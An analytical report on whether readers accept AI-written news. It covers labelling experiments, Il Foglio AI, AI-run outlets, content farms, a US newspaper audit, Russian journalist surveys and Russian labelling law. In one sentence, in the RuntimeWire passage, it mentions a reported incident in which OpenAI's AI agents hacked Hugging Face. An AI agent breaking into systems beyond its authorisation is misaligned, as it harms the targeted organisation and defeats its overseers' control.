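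Doubts about accuracy look real but small, and they shrink when someone explains the technology. Objections to who produces the news seem harder to remove and probably matter more for a whole outlet. None of these experiments quite ran a direct test, which would give everyone the same AI-written article and tell a random half that a named editor had checked it and would answer for mistakes, without adding anything else about AI.

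### Paid readers and invented outlets

Most participants saw one text or a handful of headlines in a few minutes. Readers of a real outlet come back for months and could get used to AI or grow more irritated with each mistake. The German follow-up suggests that some reactions fade. In February 2026, a year after the quiz, a survey of 1,683 people found no remaining effect on concern about misinformation.

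Being paid to finish a survey also gives people a reason to read an article they would have skipped at home, so these experiments measure opinions of a text better than refusal to open it. Toff and Simon's participants were younger, more educated and more liberal than Americans in general.

An invented outlet such as Intelligent Press has no reputation or regular readers. Familiarity with a real newspaper might make readers more forgiving of its use of AI, or make them feel betrayed. This matters for the Rambler&Co poll because, according to CNews, it asked about a favourite outlet. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* tested notices at ten real newsrooms that already used AI regularly, and found that the notices both helped and hurt trust.

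The main experiments took place in the United States, Britain, Switzerland and Germany. Licenji and Hoxha found few studies that compared countries, and they searched only for publications in English, so they would have missed any experiment published in Russian. Russians might react less strongly than Americans to a label, since fewer of them told VTsIOM that they would think worse of a news article made with AI, though those answers also show only what people said they would do.

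## What happened when outlets let AI write the news

Outlets written entirely by AI already existed when Rambler&Co asked its visitors to imagine one. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jindex.ai, a database of AI projects in journalism, lists about 30 news outlets built around AI. The most widely reported sales figure comes from an earlier experiment at *Il Foglio*, a small national newspaper in Italy.

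### A month of Il Foglio AI

In 2024 *Il Foglio* hid AI-written articles among its ordinary ones and gave readers who spotted them a free subscription and a bottle of champagne. On 18 March 2025 it launched Il Foglio AI, a four-page daily supplement for which ChatGPT wrote everything, including the headlines. Each issue had about 22 articles and three editorials. The supplement ran for a month, in print and online. The newspaper's price stayed the same, according to 9colonne's *Italy's Il Foglio will be the first newspaper made entirely by AI*.

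People still chose the supplement's topics, some of which came from the newspaper's noon meeting. The editor, Claudio Cerasa, describes the rest of the process in *A one-month experiment*, an April 2025 review written as a dialogue with the chatbot. A typical prompt specified the topic, style, length, tone, editorial line and what the article should prove. The news agency AFP reported that the paper's 20 or so journalists wrote the requests, but Cerasa, who worked with two assistants, says he structured every article himself.

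Cerasa told Columbia Journalism Review for *The Experiment* (2025) that he dropped articles with many errors but left in a few wrong names and dates to show readers what AI gets wrong. He did not correct texts by hand, but sent some back to ChatGPT with new instructions. ChatGPT kept writing about Donald Trump as if he were still campaigning, so those articles needed a rewrite almost every day. Cerasa also asked for a different line on editorials he disagreed with, including one that called the Mercosur trade deal dangerous and another that blamed America and the West for escalation in the Middle East. When ChatGPT invented antisemitic incidents, he asked for a rewrite in one case but not in another, to test whether it would learn.

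Leaving known errors in print makes sense in a month-long demonstration but would be a strange policy for an outlet that people rely on for news. Each article did at least carry a note that AI had written it, and none had a byline.

### Who bought the extra copies

Newsstand sales rose by 60% on the first day, according to Cerasa's own tracking. When the trial ended, he told Reuters that it had been a big success and had boosted sales (*Italian newspaper gives free rein to AI, admires its irony*, 2025). These statements don't show whether sales stayed high all month or fell back after a few days.

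The numbers involved were small. *Il Foglio* printed about 4.7 million copies over 308 issues in 2024, or 15,300 per issue, down from about 16,800 in 2023, according to AGCOM, the Italian communications regulator. Newsstand sales cannot exceed the print run, so if the usual run was still about 15,300 in March 2025, a 60% rise meant at most about 9,000 extra copies. News media around the world covered the launch, and curiosity alone could easily explain a rise of that size.

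Buying the newspaper also did not require accepting AI. The supplement came with the ordinary *Il Foglio* at the usual price, so buyers could throw it away unread. News Minimalist's *Il Foglio prints world's first fully AI-generated newspaper* reports that 90% of readers' reactions were positive, though some readers worried about the quality of the human-written articles. It does not explain who counted the reactions or how. Readers who ignored the supplement had little reason to write in about it.

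Cerasa stopped the daily edition after a month, citing the editors' workload. He called the edition "beautiful but unmanageable, too exhausting". He replaced it with a four-page weekly section on Tuesdays, mainly about technology, and promised to label any AI-written article in the rest of the newspaper.

AI was still writing for *Il Foglio* in the summer of 2026. *Notes to Mattarella on the relationship between journalism and AI* (2026), an open letter to Italy's president, is signed "Foglio AI". The next day, Il Foglio (2026) published its AI's review of an interview Cerasa had given to the German newspaper *taz*. In the interview, he said that every AI article still starts with a prompt from him, that the AI makes things up if the prompt is vague, and that the experiment had led to new hires.

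AI has openly written for a human newspaper for more than 16 months, which suggests that its readers did not leave in large numbers. But Cerasa had other reasons to continue. In his April review he planned workshops, books and an agency selling services to companies, which could all earn money even if few people read the weekly section.

### Newsrooms built around AI

The newer outlets are not offshoots of human-written newspapers. The American site RuntimeWire, which the technologist Ryan Merket founded in May 2026, became known for a scoop about an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed details of the incident at a security conference. Merket noticed the disclosure in a live transcript and fed it to his system, which checked it against official material and earlier records. The first version of the story went online about six minutes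 later, three hours before *Wired* published its own. Merket decided the story was worth publishing, and he puts his own name on every article because he is responsible for them all.

Redazione Zero, a general news site in Italy, gives people a smaller role. Every morning, two agents that use models from Anthropic and OpenAI gather news separately. The system then chooses and writes the stories, other AI programs check them and can block publication, and an AI editor explains the day's choices in an editorial. The publisher, Emilio Salmeri, sets the rules but does not see stories before they appear. He told Kahn that he is responsible for what the site publishes. His rules ban all crime and court reporting, as well as medical advice, which are some of the subjects where a mistake could do the most harm.

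Daily News, an American company that Ancestry.com co-founder Paul Allen launched in October 2026, has the clearest business model. Anyone it accepts can run a local paper of AI-written articles, based mostly on government documents and transcripts of public meetings. Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating local news* counted 45 papers in early December. Thirty-four had a human editor, who could make as many or as few decisions as they liked. The other 11 carried the label "Automated edition: this paper has no local editor yet." One editor, a part-time lawyer, spends four to six hours a day running papers for San Jose, San Francisco and Oakland.

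| Outlet | What readers can see | Human role before publication | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Il Foglio AI | AI note on every article | Editor writes prompts and rejects or sends back drafts | Daily for a month, then weekly; AI articles still appearing in August 2026 |
| RuntimeWire | A page about its bots, but the founder's byline on every story | Varies; the founder sets the rules for automatic publication | Publishing since May 2026 |
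| Redazione Zero | A public charter with the system's rules | None | Publishing in autumn 2026 |
| Daily News | "Automated edition" label on 11 papers; articles credited to "desks" | Varies by editor; none on the automated editions | Publishing since October 2026 |

RuntimeWire's scoop shows that an AI newsroom can be fast, but people may have read that one story and never returned. Daily News has published its prices and reported that 210 people have applied to be editors so far. Those applications measure interest in running a paper, which may be much greater than interest in reading one.

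At Daily News's prices, such a paper could survive even if most of its town refused to read it. Editors pay Daily News at least $299 a month and, once subscriptions have covered that, half of any further revenue. If a subscription cost $5 a month (an invented price), 60 subscribers would cover the minimum fee, though not the editor's time. If 6.2% of adults in an American town paid, the same share who said they would in the Swiss survey, a town with fewer than 1,000 adults could supply those 60 subscribers.

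*An All-AI News Outlet Alarms Argentine Media* (White, 2026) lists reports of an all-AI news outlet in Argentina and an AI-run science site in French. There seems to be no documented Russian equivalent with audience figures. The closest may be the AI news digest in the middle of Rambler's home page. Rambler&Co could count how many regular visitors open it and how many scroll past.

### Two networks that closed

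Nota, an American company that also sells publishing tools, set up 11 AI-written local news sites in counties with little or no local coverage, from California to Georgia. It took them all down in April 2026, after local journalists recognised their own reporting on the sites, copied without credit. The tools business continued, according to *Nota shut its eleven-site AI local news network in 2026* (Kalau, 2026).

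The network failed because of where it got its news, and there is no sign that readers drove it out by refusing AI. A program can summarise a council meeting from a transcript, but a person has to interview the neighbours after a fire. A site with no reporters can leave such stories out or take them from someone else. Cerasa had a milder form of this problem when he gave ChatGPT links to existing articles to rewrite and it copied too much from them. Daily News avoids some of this risk by relying on public records, but it will miss whatever the records leave out.

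Prism News was much larger and disappeared faster. All 200 of its AI-generated local sites were gone by August 2026, after only a few months, according to Interlochen Public Radio's *Prism News disappears into thin air* (2026). Low readership, high costs, legal trouble or a change of plan could each explain the closure, so it is not evidence that readers objected to AI.

### Sites that do not tell their readers

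Many more AI-written sites keep quiet about who writes them. NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, had found 3,006 "AI content farms" in 16 languages, including Russian, by March 2026. Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, list four conditions for including a site:

- AI clearly produces a substantial portion of the content.
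- There is strong evidence that the site publishes it without significant human oversight.
- An average reader could assume that human journalists wrote it.
- The site does not clearly disclose that AI produces its content.

NewsGuard's (2026) announcement of a new detection service, published the same month, omits the condition about oversight. The service uses software from Pangram Labs to find sites with a lot of AI text, and NewsGuard's analysts then remove false positives. The count had more than doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. Growth from about 1,500 to 3,000 in a year averages only about 125 sites a month, so either new sites were appearing much faster by March or the new software was better at finding them. NewsGuard sells the list to advertisers, which gives it a reason to present the problem as large and urgent.

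Traffic to these sites is very weak evidence of whether people accept AI-written news. NewsGuard counts only sites that do not clearly disclose their use of AI, so someone who would refuse to read an AI-written outlet could visit one of these sites every day without knowing it.

Their income does not depend on satisfied readers either. Automated systems place most of the advertising without regard to quality, and a visitor who leaves after ten seconds may still have loaded the adverts. In October 2025 a site called News 24 published a false story that Coca-Cola had threatened to drop its Super Bowl sponsorship. Coca-Cola does not sponsor the Super Bowl, but the page carried adverts for Expedia, AT&T and other large companies. Some sites do not need advertising. NewsGuard linked 358 of them to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation whose sites imitate local newspapers in the United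 States and Europe.

Established outlets can also turn to AI. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, found that one person, who appeared to be making heavy use of AI, was producing most of the business site Quartz at more than 50 stories a day, or about one every ten minutes of an eight-hour day. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) describe in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* how Brown Brothers Media bought such sites and filled them with AI content, then stopped publishing, at least temporarily, after an investigation by the technology site Futurism. Because these sites had readers before they turned to AI, their traffic could in principle show how many left, but not whether they left because they objected to AI. They could have left because the articles got worse, and readers who did not know about the AI could not object to it.

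### The readers an outlet never sees

Even when an outlet is open about using AI, its audience figures can't show how many people refuse to read it for that reason, because they count only people willing to read it. Suppose a Daily News paper opens in a town of 1,000 adults and gets 60 subscribers. The other 940 could be 370 people who refuse to read it because AI writes it and 570 who aren't interested, or all 940 could be uninterested with no objection to AI. The subscribers might be delighted in either case, and a survey of them would miss anyone who refused.

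The Rambler&Co poll recorded only what people said they would do, but it did include people who say they would refuse. No number of successful AI outlets could disprove the 37% figure, because their readers could all come from the other 63%. The closures do not confirm the figure either.

Il Foglio AI is the best evidence that some people take a look when a newspaper announces that AI is writing articles. Nobody has published figures on how many of them kept reading. The case also cannot show how many readers would leave a newspaper written only by AI, because *Il Foglio* kept publishing its human-written pages.

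A direct test would need an outlet with existing subscribers. It could openly offer a randomly chosen half of them an edition written entirely by AI in place of the usual one, then compare cancellations and visits between the two halves over several months. Until someone does this, the 37% should worry publishers who want to replace their journalists more than those starting a new AI outlet. An established newspaper could lose readers it already has, while a new site needs only enough readers who don't mind news written by AI.

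## How much news AI already writes and whether readers can tell

People can only avoid an AI-written outlet if they know AI writes it. The Rambler&Co poll told respondents this in the question. If a real outlet didn't disclose it and half of the 37% never found out, the outlet would lose at most 18 or 19 of those 37 percentage points. Readers can't reliably learn it from the publisher or work it out from the text.

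### An audit of American newspapers

The most detailed measurement of AI text in ordinary newspapers is in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between 15 June and 15 September 2025, and ran them through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed, meaning that some passages looked AI-written and others human-written. The total was 9.1%, or about 17,000 articles.

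These labels do not separate AI authorship from AI assistance. If a reporter does all the interviews and a chatbot writes the article from the notes, Pangram labels it "AI-generated". A "mixed" article could be a chatbot's draft that an editor partly rewrote, or a reporter's story with a machine-written introduction. The 5.2% is therefore the share of texts with AI wording throughout, some of which may rest on a good deal of human work.

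A reader of ten articles picked at random from the whole collection would have a 62% chance of seeing at least one that Pangram had flagged. At newspapers with a circulation above 100,000, where the rate was 1.7%, the chance would be about 16%. Rates varied even more by owner, with Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media above 15% and Hearst below 1%. Weather had the highest rate of any subject, at 27.7%, compared with 5.2% for crime and justice and 4.3% for war and conflict. American publishers seem to use AI most for the kind of routine material that Rambler&Co's visitors were also more willing to leave to AI.

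False alarms cannot explain much of the 9.1%. Pangram Labs, which makes the detector, puts its false-alarm rate on news at 0.001%, and a test by two economists found 0.08%. Russell and colleagues also ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, when ChatGPT was not yet in general use, and it flagged five, or 0.10%. Even at that rate, the main collection would contain fewer than 200 false alarms. False alarms matter more where AI use is rare. Pangram flagged 0.71% of news articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, so false alarms could account for about one in seven of those flags.

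The team also compared Pangram with another detector, GPTZero, on 1,000 articles. GPTZero gave the same label to 98.4% of the articles Pangram labeled human and 78.4% of those it labeled AI. If those articles were typical, GPTZero would have flagged about 8.6% of the whole collection. That is nearly the same share as Pangram flagged, but some of the articles would be different, so the overall share is more reliable than the label on any single article.

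Detectors also miss some AI-written text. When the researchers translated 300 articles into 12 languages with GPT-4.1, the AI scores fell by 13% on average, so the true share could be higher than 9.1%. Pangram flagged 8% of articles in English and 31% of those in other languages, most of them in Spanish. The drop in scores after translation suggests that machine translation is not the main reason for that gap.

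Pangram Labs has a commercial interest in these findings, and some of the researchers work there. NewsGuard's count of AI content farms also relies on Pangram's software. If the software had an undiscovered weakness, several of the best-known figures on AI-written news would be wrong for the same reason.

### What newspapers told their readers

The researchers then read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found a notice of AI use in only seven. They found no public AI policy at 186 of the newspapers. Of the other 14, twelve had a policy that allowed AI and two had one that banned it.

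One newspaper in the audit, the *Argonaut*, closely resembles the outlet in Rambler&Co's question. It published articles under the names of reporters who appear to be invented, and Pangram labelled all their work as AI-generated. The researchers could find no details about any of the staff.

AI text also reaches readers under names they trust. In the three national newspapers, Pangram flagged 4.5% of opinion articles in the summer of 2025, over six times the rate for news. Most of the flagged articles carried the bylines of guest writers, including senators, chief executives and Nobel laureates. Veteran columnists had rates below 0.5%. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of opinion articles it flagged rose from 0.1%, no more than the false-alarm rate, to 3.4%.

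Even a newspaper whose journalists never use AI may still print AI text. Pangram classed one article in California's *Calexico Chronicle* as human-written, but the researchers noticed a quotation in it that AI had probably written before someone sent it to the reporter. Press releases make this more likely. *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written* (Aerts 2026, for Pangram Labs) reports that 48% of releases on PR Newswire, the largest American distributor, contained AI text in June 2026, about twice the rate of a year earlier. If newspapers have moved in the same direction since the audit, its figure of 9.1% is now too low, though press offices have fewer reasons than newsrooms to limit their use of AI.

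The lack of disclosure matters more because the AI articles were less accurate. The researchers checked 100 articles classified as AI-generated and 100 classified as human-written, and found at least one invented or unsupported claim in 41 of the AI articles and five of the human ones. Typical errors included made-up quotations, wrong statistics and wrong dates. AI may not explain the whole difference, because the papers that used it most were small ones, which have fewer editors to catch mistakes. The models of summer 2025 were also weaker than today's. Still, any checking before publication missed these errors.

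### How Russian journalists use AI

The audit does not cover Russia. Surveys of Russian journalists count how many say they use AI, but cannot measure how much of the published text it wrote.

The largest recent figures come from Pressfeed, a service that connects journalists with companies' experts. It surveyed 224 journalists, editors and media experts online in August and September 2026, according to ComNews' *Нейросети стали главным инструментом работы почти 70% журналистов с информацией* (2026). About 95% used AI at work, up from 65% in 2024, and nearly 60% used it every day, up from 23%. ChatGPT was the most popular service, used by 74%, followed by China's DeepSeek at 51%. A third used Alice AI, from the Russian company Yandex.

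Among those who used AI, the share who searched for and analysed information with it rose from 38% to 69%. AI use also grew, so the share of all respondents who used it this way rose from about a quarter to about two-thirds. Pressfeed concluded that AI was no longer mainly a tool for writing texts. Search did overtake writing in the ranking, but 60% in the same survey still used AI to write texts, and 63% to paraphrase or translate.

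It is impossible to tell how much of that writing AI authored, because the 60% includes both journalists who ask for a first paragraph and those who ask for a whole article. Among respondents, 48% complained that AI texts need a lot of manual reworking, which suggests that many do rework them, and 70% named poor accuracy as the main drawback. Some predicted in their own words that media run entirely by AI would appear within two or three years.

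In a more reassuring survey from July, 93% of media workers said they always check material made by AI. The non-profit organisation Dialog Regiony ran it with the New Media Workshop, which is part of "Russia – Land of Opportunity", a presidential platform. CNews attributes the results to the platform's representatives. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Более 350 медиаэкспертов, два дня и один вывод* (2026) gives the method as "river sampling", another form of opt-in polling, which recruits people as they browse the web. The organisers questioned 230 media workers and, separately, 1,300 members of the public, and presented the results at their own training event in Moscow.

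Only 42% of the media workers used AI for content, compared with Pressfeed's 95%. Part of the gap comes from the surveys asking different questions, since someone can use AI for transcripts and searches without producing content with it. The surveys also reached different people, and Pressfeed's respondents were all people who answered an online service's survey about AI.

It is unclear whether the 93% refers to all respondents or only to those who use AI for content. If only to those who use AI, it would be a share of about 97 people, about seven of whom did not always check. Either way, the figure relies on professionals' own accounts of whether they do their professional duty. "Checking" can mean reading the text once for sense or calling everyone quoted in it, and only calling them would reliably catch an invented quotation. Researchers could test the claim by looking for errors in published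 Russian articles, using the American researchers' approach.

The public in the same July survey was much less trusting. About 31% trusted AI, and 20% trusted AI-generated content. That leaves up to 80% who did not trust such content, compared with the 37% who would refuse a fully AI-written outlet. Many Russians apparently read things they do not trust, or think they can pick out what is reliable.

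### Confidence and ability

Most Russian internet users believe they can recognise AI content. Faves and the AI platform LibraChat surveyed 1,217 adults online between 13 and 25 May 2026, and 70% said they were good at it. CNews reports that confidence was highest among people aged 31 to 40, at 85%, and lowest among those under 30, at 56%. Faves warned that such confidence often doesn't match people's actual ability, and called young people the most advanced group in this respect.

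Dmitry Gusev, a member of the Russian parliament, used the same number to argue the opposite when he introduced a bill on AI labels in June. He said that 70% of citizens could not tell an AI video from a real one, according to Sostav, which gives no source for his figure. Both figures could be right, since the poll recorded how people rate their own ability and covered all kinds of content, not just video.

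In a blind test, people judge texts without knowing who wrote them. If half the texts are by AI, guessing is right 50% of the time, and people in early tests did little better. When OpenAI showed people short news articles by its GPT-3 model in 2020, they were right 52% of the time. Russell and colleagues cite this work, among others, as evidence that readers rarely detect AI writing without cues and experience.

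Experience with chatbots makes a large difference. Three members of the audit team, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), had tested this in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*. They used 300 English non-fiction articles, half written by people and half by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro. People who rarely used chatbots did about as well as chance. The majority verdict of five people who often used them for writing was wrong on only one article, even though the researchers had disguised some of the AI texts by paraphrasing them or making them sound more human.

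So some of the 70% may be right about themselves, particularly those who write with AI every day. But a vote of five practised readers is much more reliable than the judgement of one person reading a newspaper. The participants also knew they were looking for AI, and the models were from 2024. Newer models write better, and their text may no longer have the patterns that gave the old ones away.

Even a skilled reader would struggle to pick out AI articles in ordinary news, because people still write most of it. Suppose a reader flags 90% of AI articles and 5% of human ones (both figures are invented). Out of 1,000 articles with the audit's 9.1% share of AI text, this reader would flag 82 AI articles and 45 human ones. At a large newspaper with a 1.7% share, the reader would flag 15 AI articles and 49 human ones, so people would have written about three-quarters of the flagged articles.

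An entire outlet should be easier to judge than a single article, because it gives readers more clues. A reader who judges each article correctly 60% of the time, and goes by the majority of their verdicts on 25 articles, would be right about the outlet about 85% of the time if the errors were independent. The errors are unlikely to be independent, because someone who misses the generic conclusion in one *Argonaut* article will probably miss it in the next. Looking up the reporters' names may work better than studying their prose, as it did for the researchers.

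### What Russian law requires

Because readers can't reliably tell when AI wrote the news, a law requiring labels would make a difference. 77% of Russians told VTsIOM that they want labels, and the Duma, the lower house of parliament, considered several versions of such a law during 2026.

The strictest bill would have required the label "Made by AI" on everything AI generates, including text. The Duma rejected it in June. Anton Gorelkin, a deputy who spoke against it, said it would be hard to implement because its sponsors had not decided at what stage someone must add the label or who would be responsible for its accuracy. His objection has some merit for newspapers. Pressfeed's respondents use AI to search, translate, write headlines and check spelling, and a rule would have to define which of these uses make an article AI's work.

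In July the Duma passed a milder government law on support for AI, with all three readings in two days, Sostav reports. Vladimir Putin signed it on 26 July, and its main provisions were due to take effect on 1 September, according to the technology site iXBT. The law lets anyone who makes audio or visual material with a large AI model add a warning. Sites with more than 500,000 users a day must give users a way to post that warning on their personal pages. RIA Novosti, in its account of the law, mentions no such provision for text and no requirement that news outlets label their own articles. The law would therefore allow Lenta.ru to publish AI-written stories without a notice.

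RIA Novosti's own story opens with a short summary labelled as the work of the agency's AI. According to the summary, the person using the model and the owner of the website agree on the format of the warning. According to the article below it, and to Sostav's report, the agreement is between the user and whoever provides access to the model. Readers who stopped at the summary would have got the law wrong, though the label gave them a reason to read the article too.

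Two stricter proposals followed in August. One, from Communist deputies, would require companies that provide access to large AI models to mark the models' output, according to RIA Novosti. The other would amend the new law and the Civil Code.

| Measure | Who would label | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Made by AI" bill | Whoever posts the material | Video, images and text | Rejected, June 2026 |
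| Law on support for AI | Users, if they wish | Audio and visual material | Signed, 26 July 2026 |
| Communist deputies' bill | Companies that provide access to models | Content made or altered with foundation models, as Parlamentskaya Gazeta describes it | Introduced, August 2026 |
| Draft amendments | Users of AI models | Images, audio and video, according to CNews | Draft, August 2026 |

Requiring AI companies to mark their models' output would avoid relying on publishers' honesty, but text is much harder to mark than pictures. An editor can copy an article into another program and leave out any visible notice.

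### Whether to tell

Russian publishers thus mostly decide for themselves, and honesty has a price. In Toff and Simon's experiment an AI label cost the outlet 0.4 points of trust out of 10. Hiding AI avoids that loss until someone finds out. If the label costs c, exposure costs d and the probability of exposure is p, concealment is cheaper only when

p × d < c

With c at 0.4 points and an invented d of 2 points, the probability must stay below 20%. An outlet with a 5% risk of exposure each year would pass that limit in its fifth year. The risk probably grows with time because old articles stay online and anyone can run them through a better detector later. Russell and colleagues used the Internet Archive to find earlier, human-written versions of stories that a reporter had since republished with AI's help.

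The evidence that being caught using AI hurts a publisher more than labelling it is weaker than publishers' talk of betrayal implies. In surveys by Pew Research Center and VTsIOM, about half of respondents said they would think worse of a news article if they learned afterwards that AI was involved. But people may not react as they say they would, and neither survey had a comparison group that was asked about an article labelled from the start. Russell and colleagues cite another Pew result, that 76% of Americans consider it important to know whether AI wrote what they are reading. This suggests that readers want to be told, but it doesn't measure how much a publisher loses by not telling them.

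However, in an experiment by Gilardi and colleagues, Swiss participants were more willing to read on if they had just learned that AI wrote their texts. But they had agreed to join a study, the researchers told them about the AI, and no newspaper had deceived them. A subscriber who learns from a rival publication that a favourite columnist does not exist might react differently. To test this, researchers would have to tell some readers beforehand, let others find out later from a third party, and track both groups' subscriptions.

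If readers start to suspect every newspaper of using AI, as some suspected real photographs in the British experiment, a newspaper that doesn't disclose its AI use may lose readers even if it is never found out. A newspaper that uses no AI can lose readers the same way, so it has a reason to say openly that it uses none.

The balance depends on what the publisher has to lose. A content farm has almost no trust to protect, so d is close to zero and it gains nothing from a label. An established newspaper with subscribers has much more at stake. Yet most of the 200 newspapers in the American sample had no public AI policy, so many may never have made a deliberate choice.

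Russell and colleagues recommend that newspapers sort uses of AI into those that need no notice, such as grammar checks, those that need one, such as summaries and deeper rewrites, and those that are forbidden, such as generating whole articles. They also want outside contributors to declare their use of AI when they submit a piece. An outlet written entirely by AI doesn't have this range of choices, because it depends on generating whole articles, which is their example of a use that a newspaper might ban.
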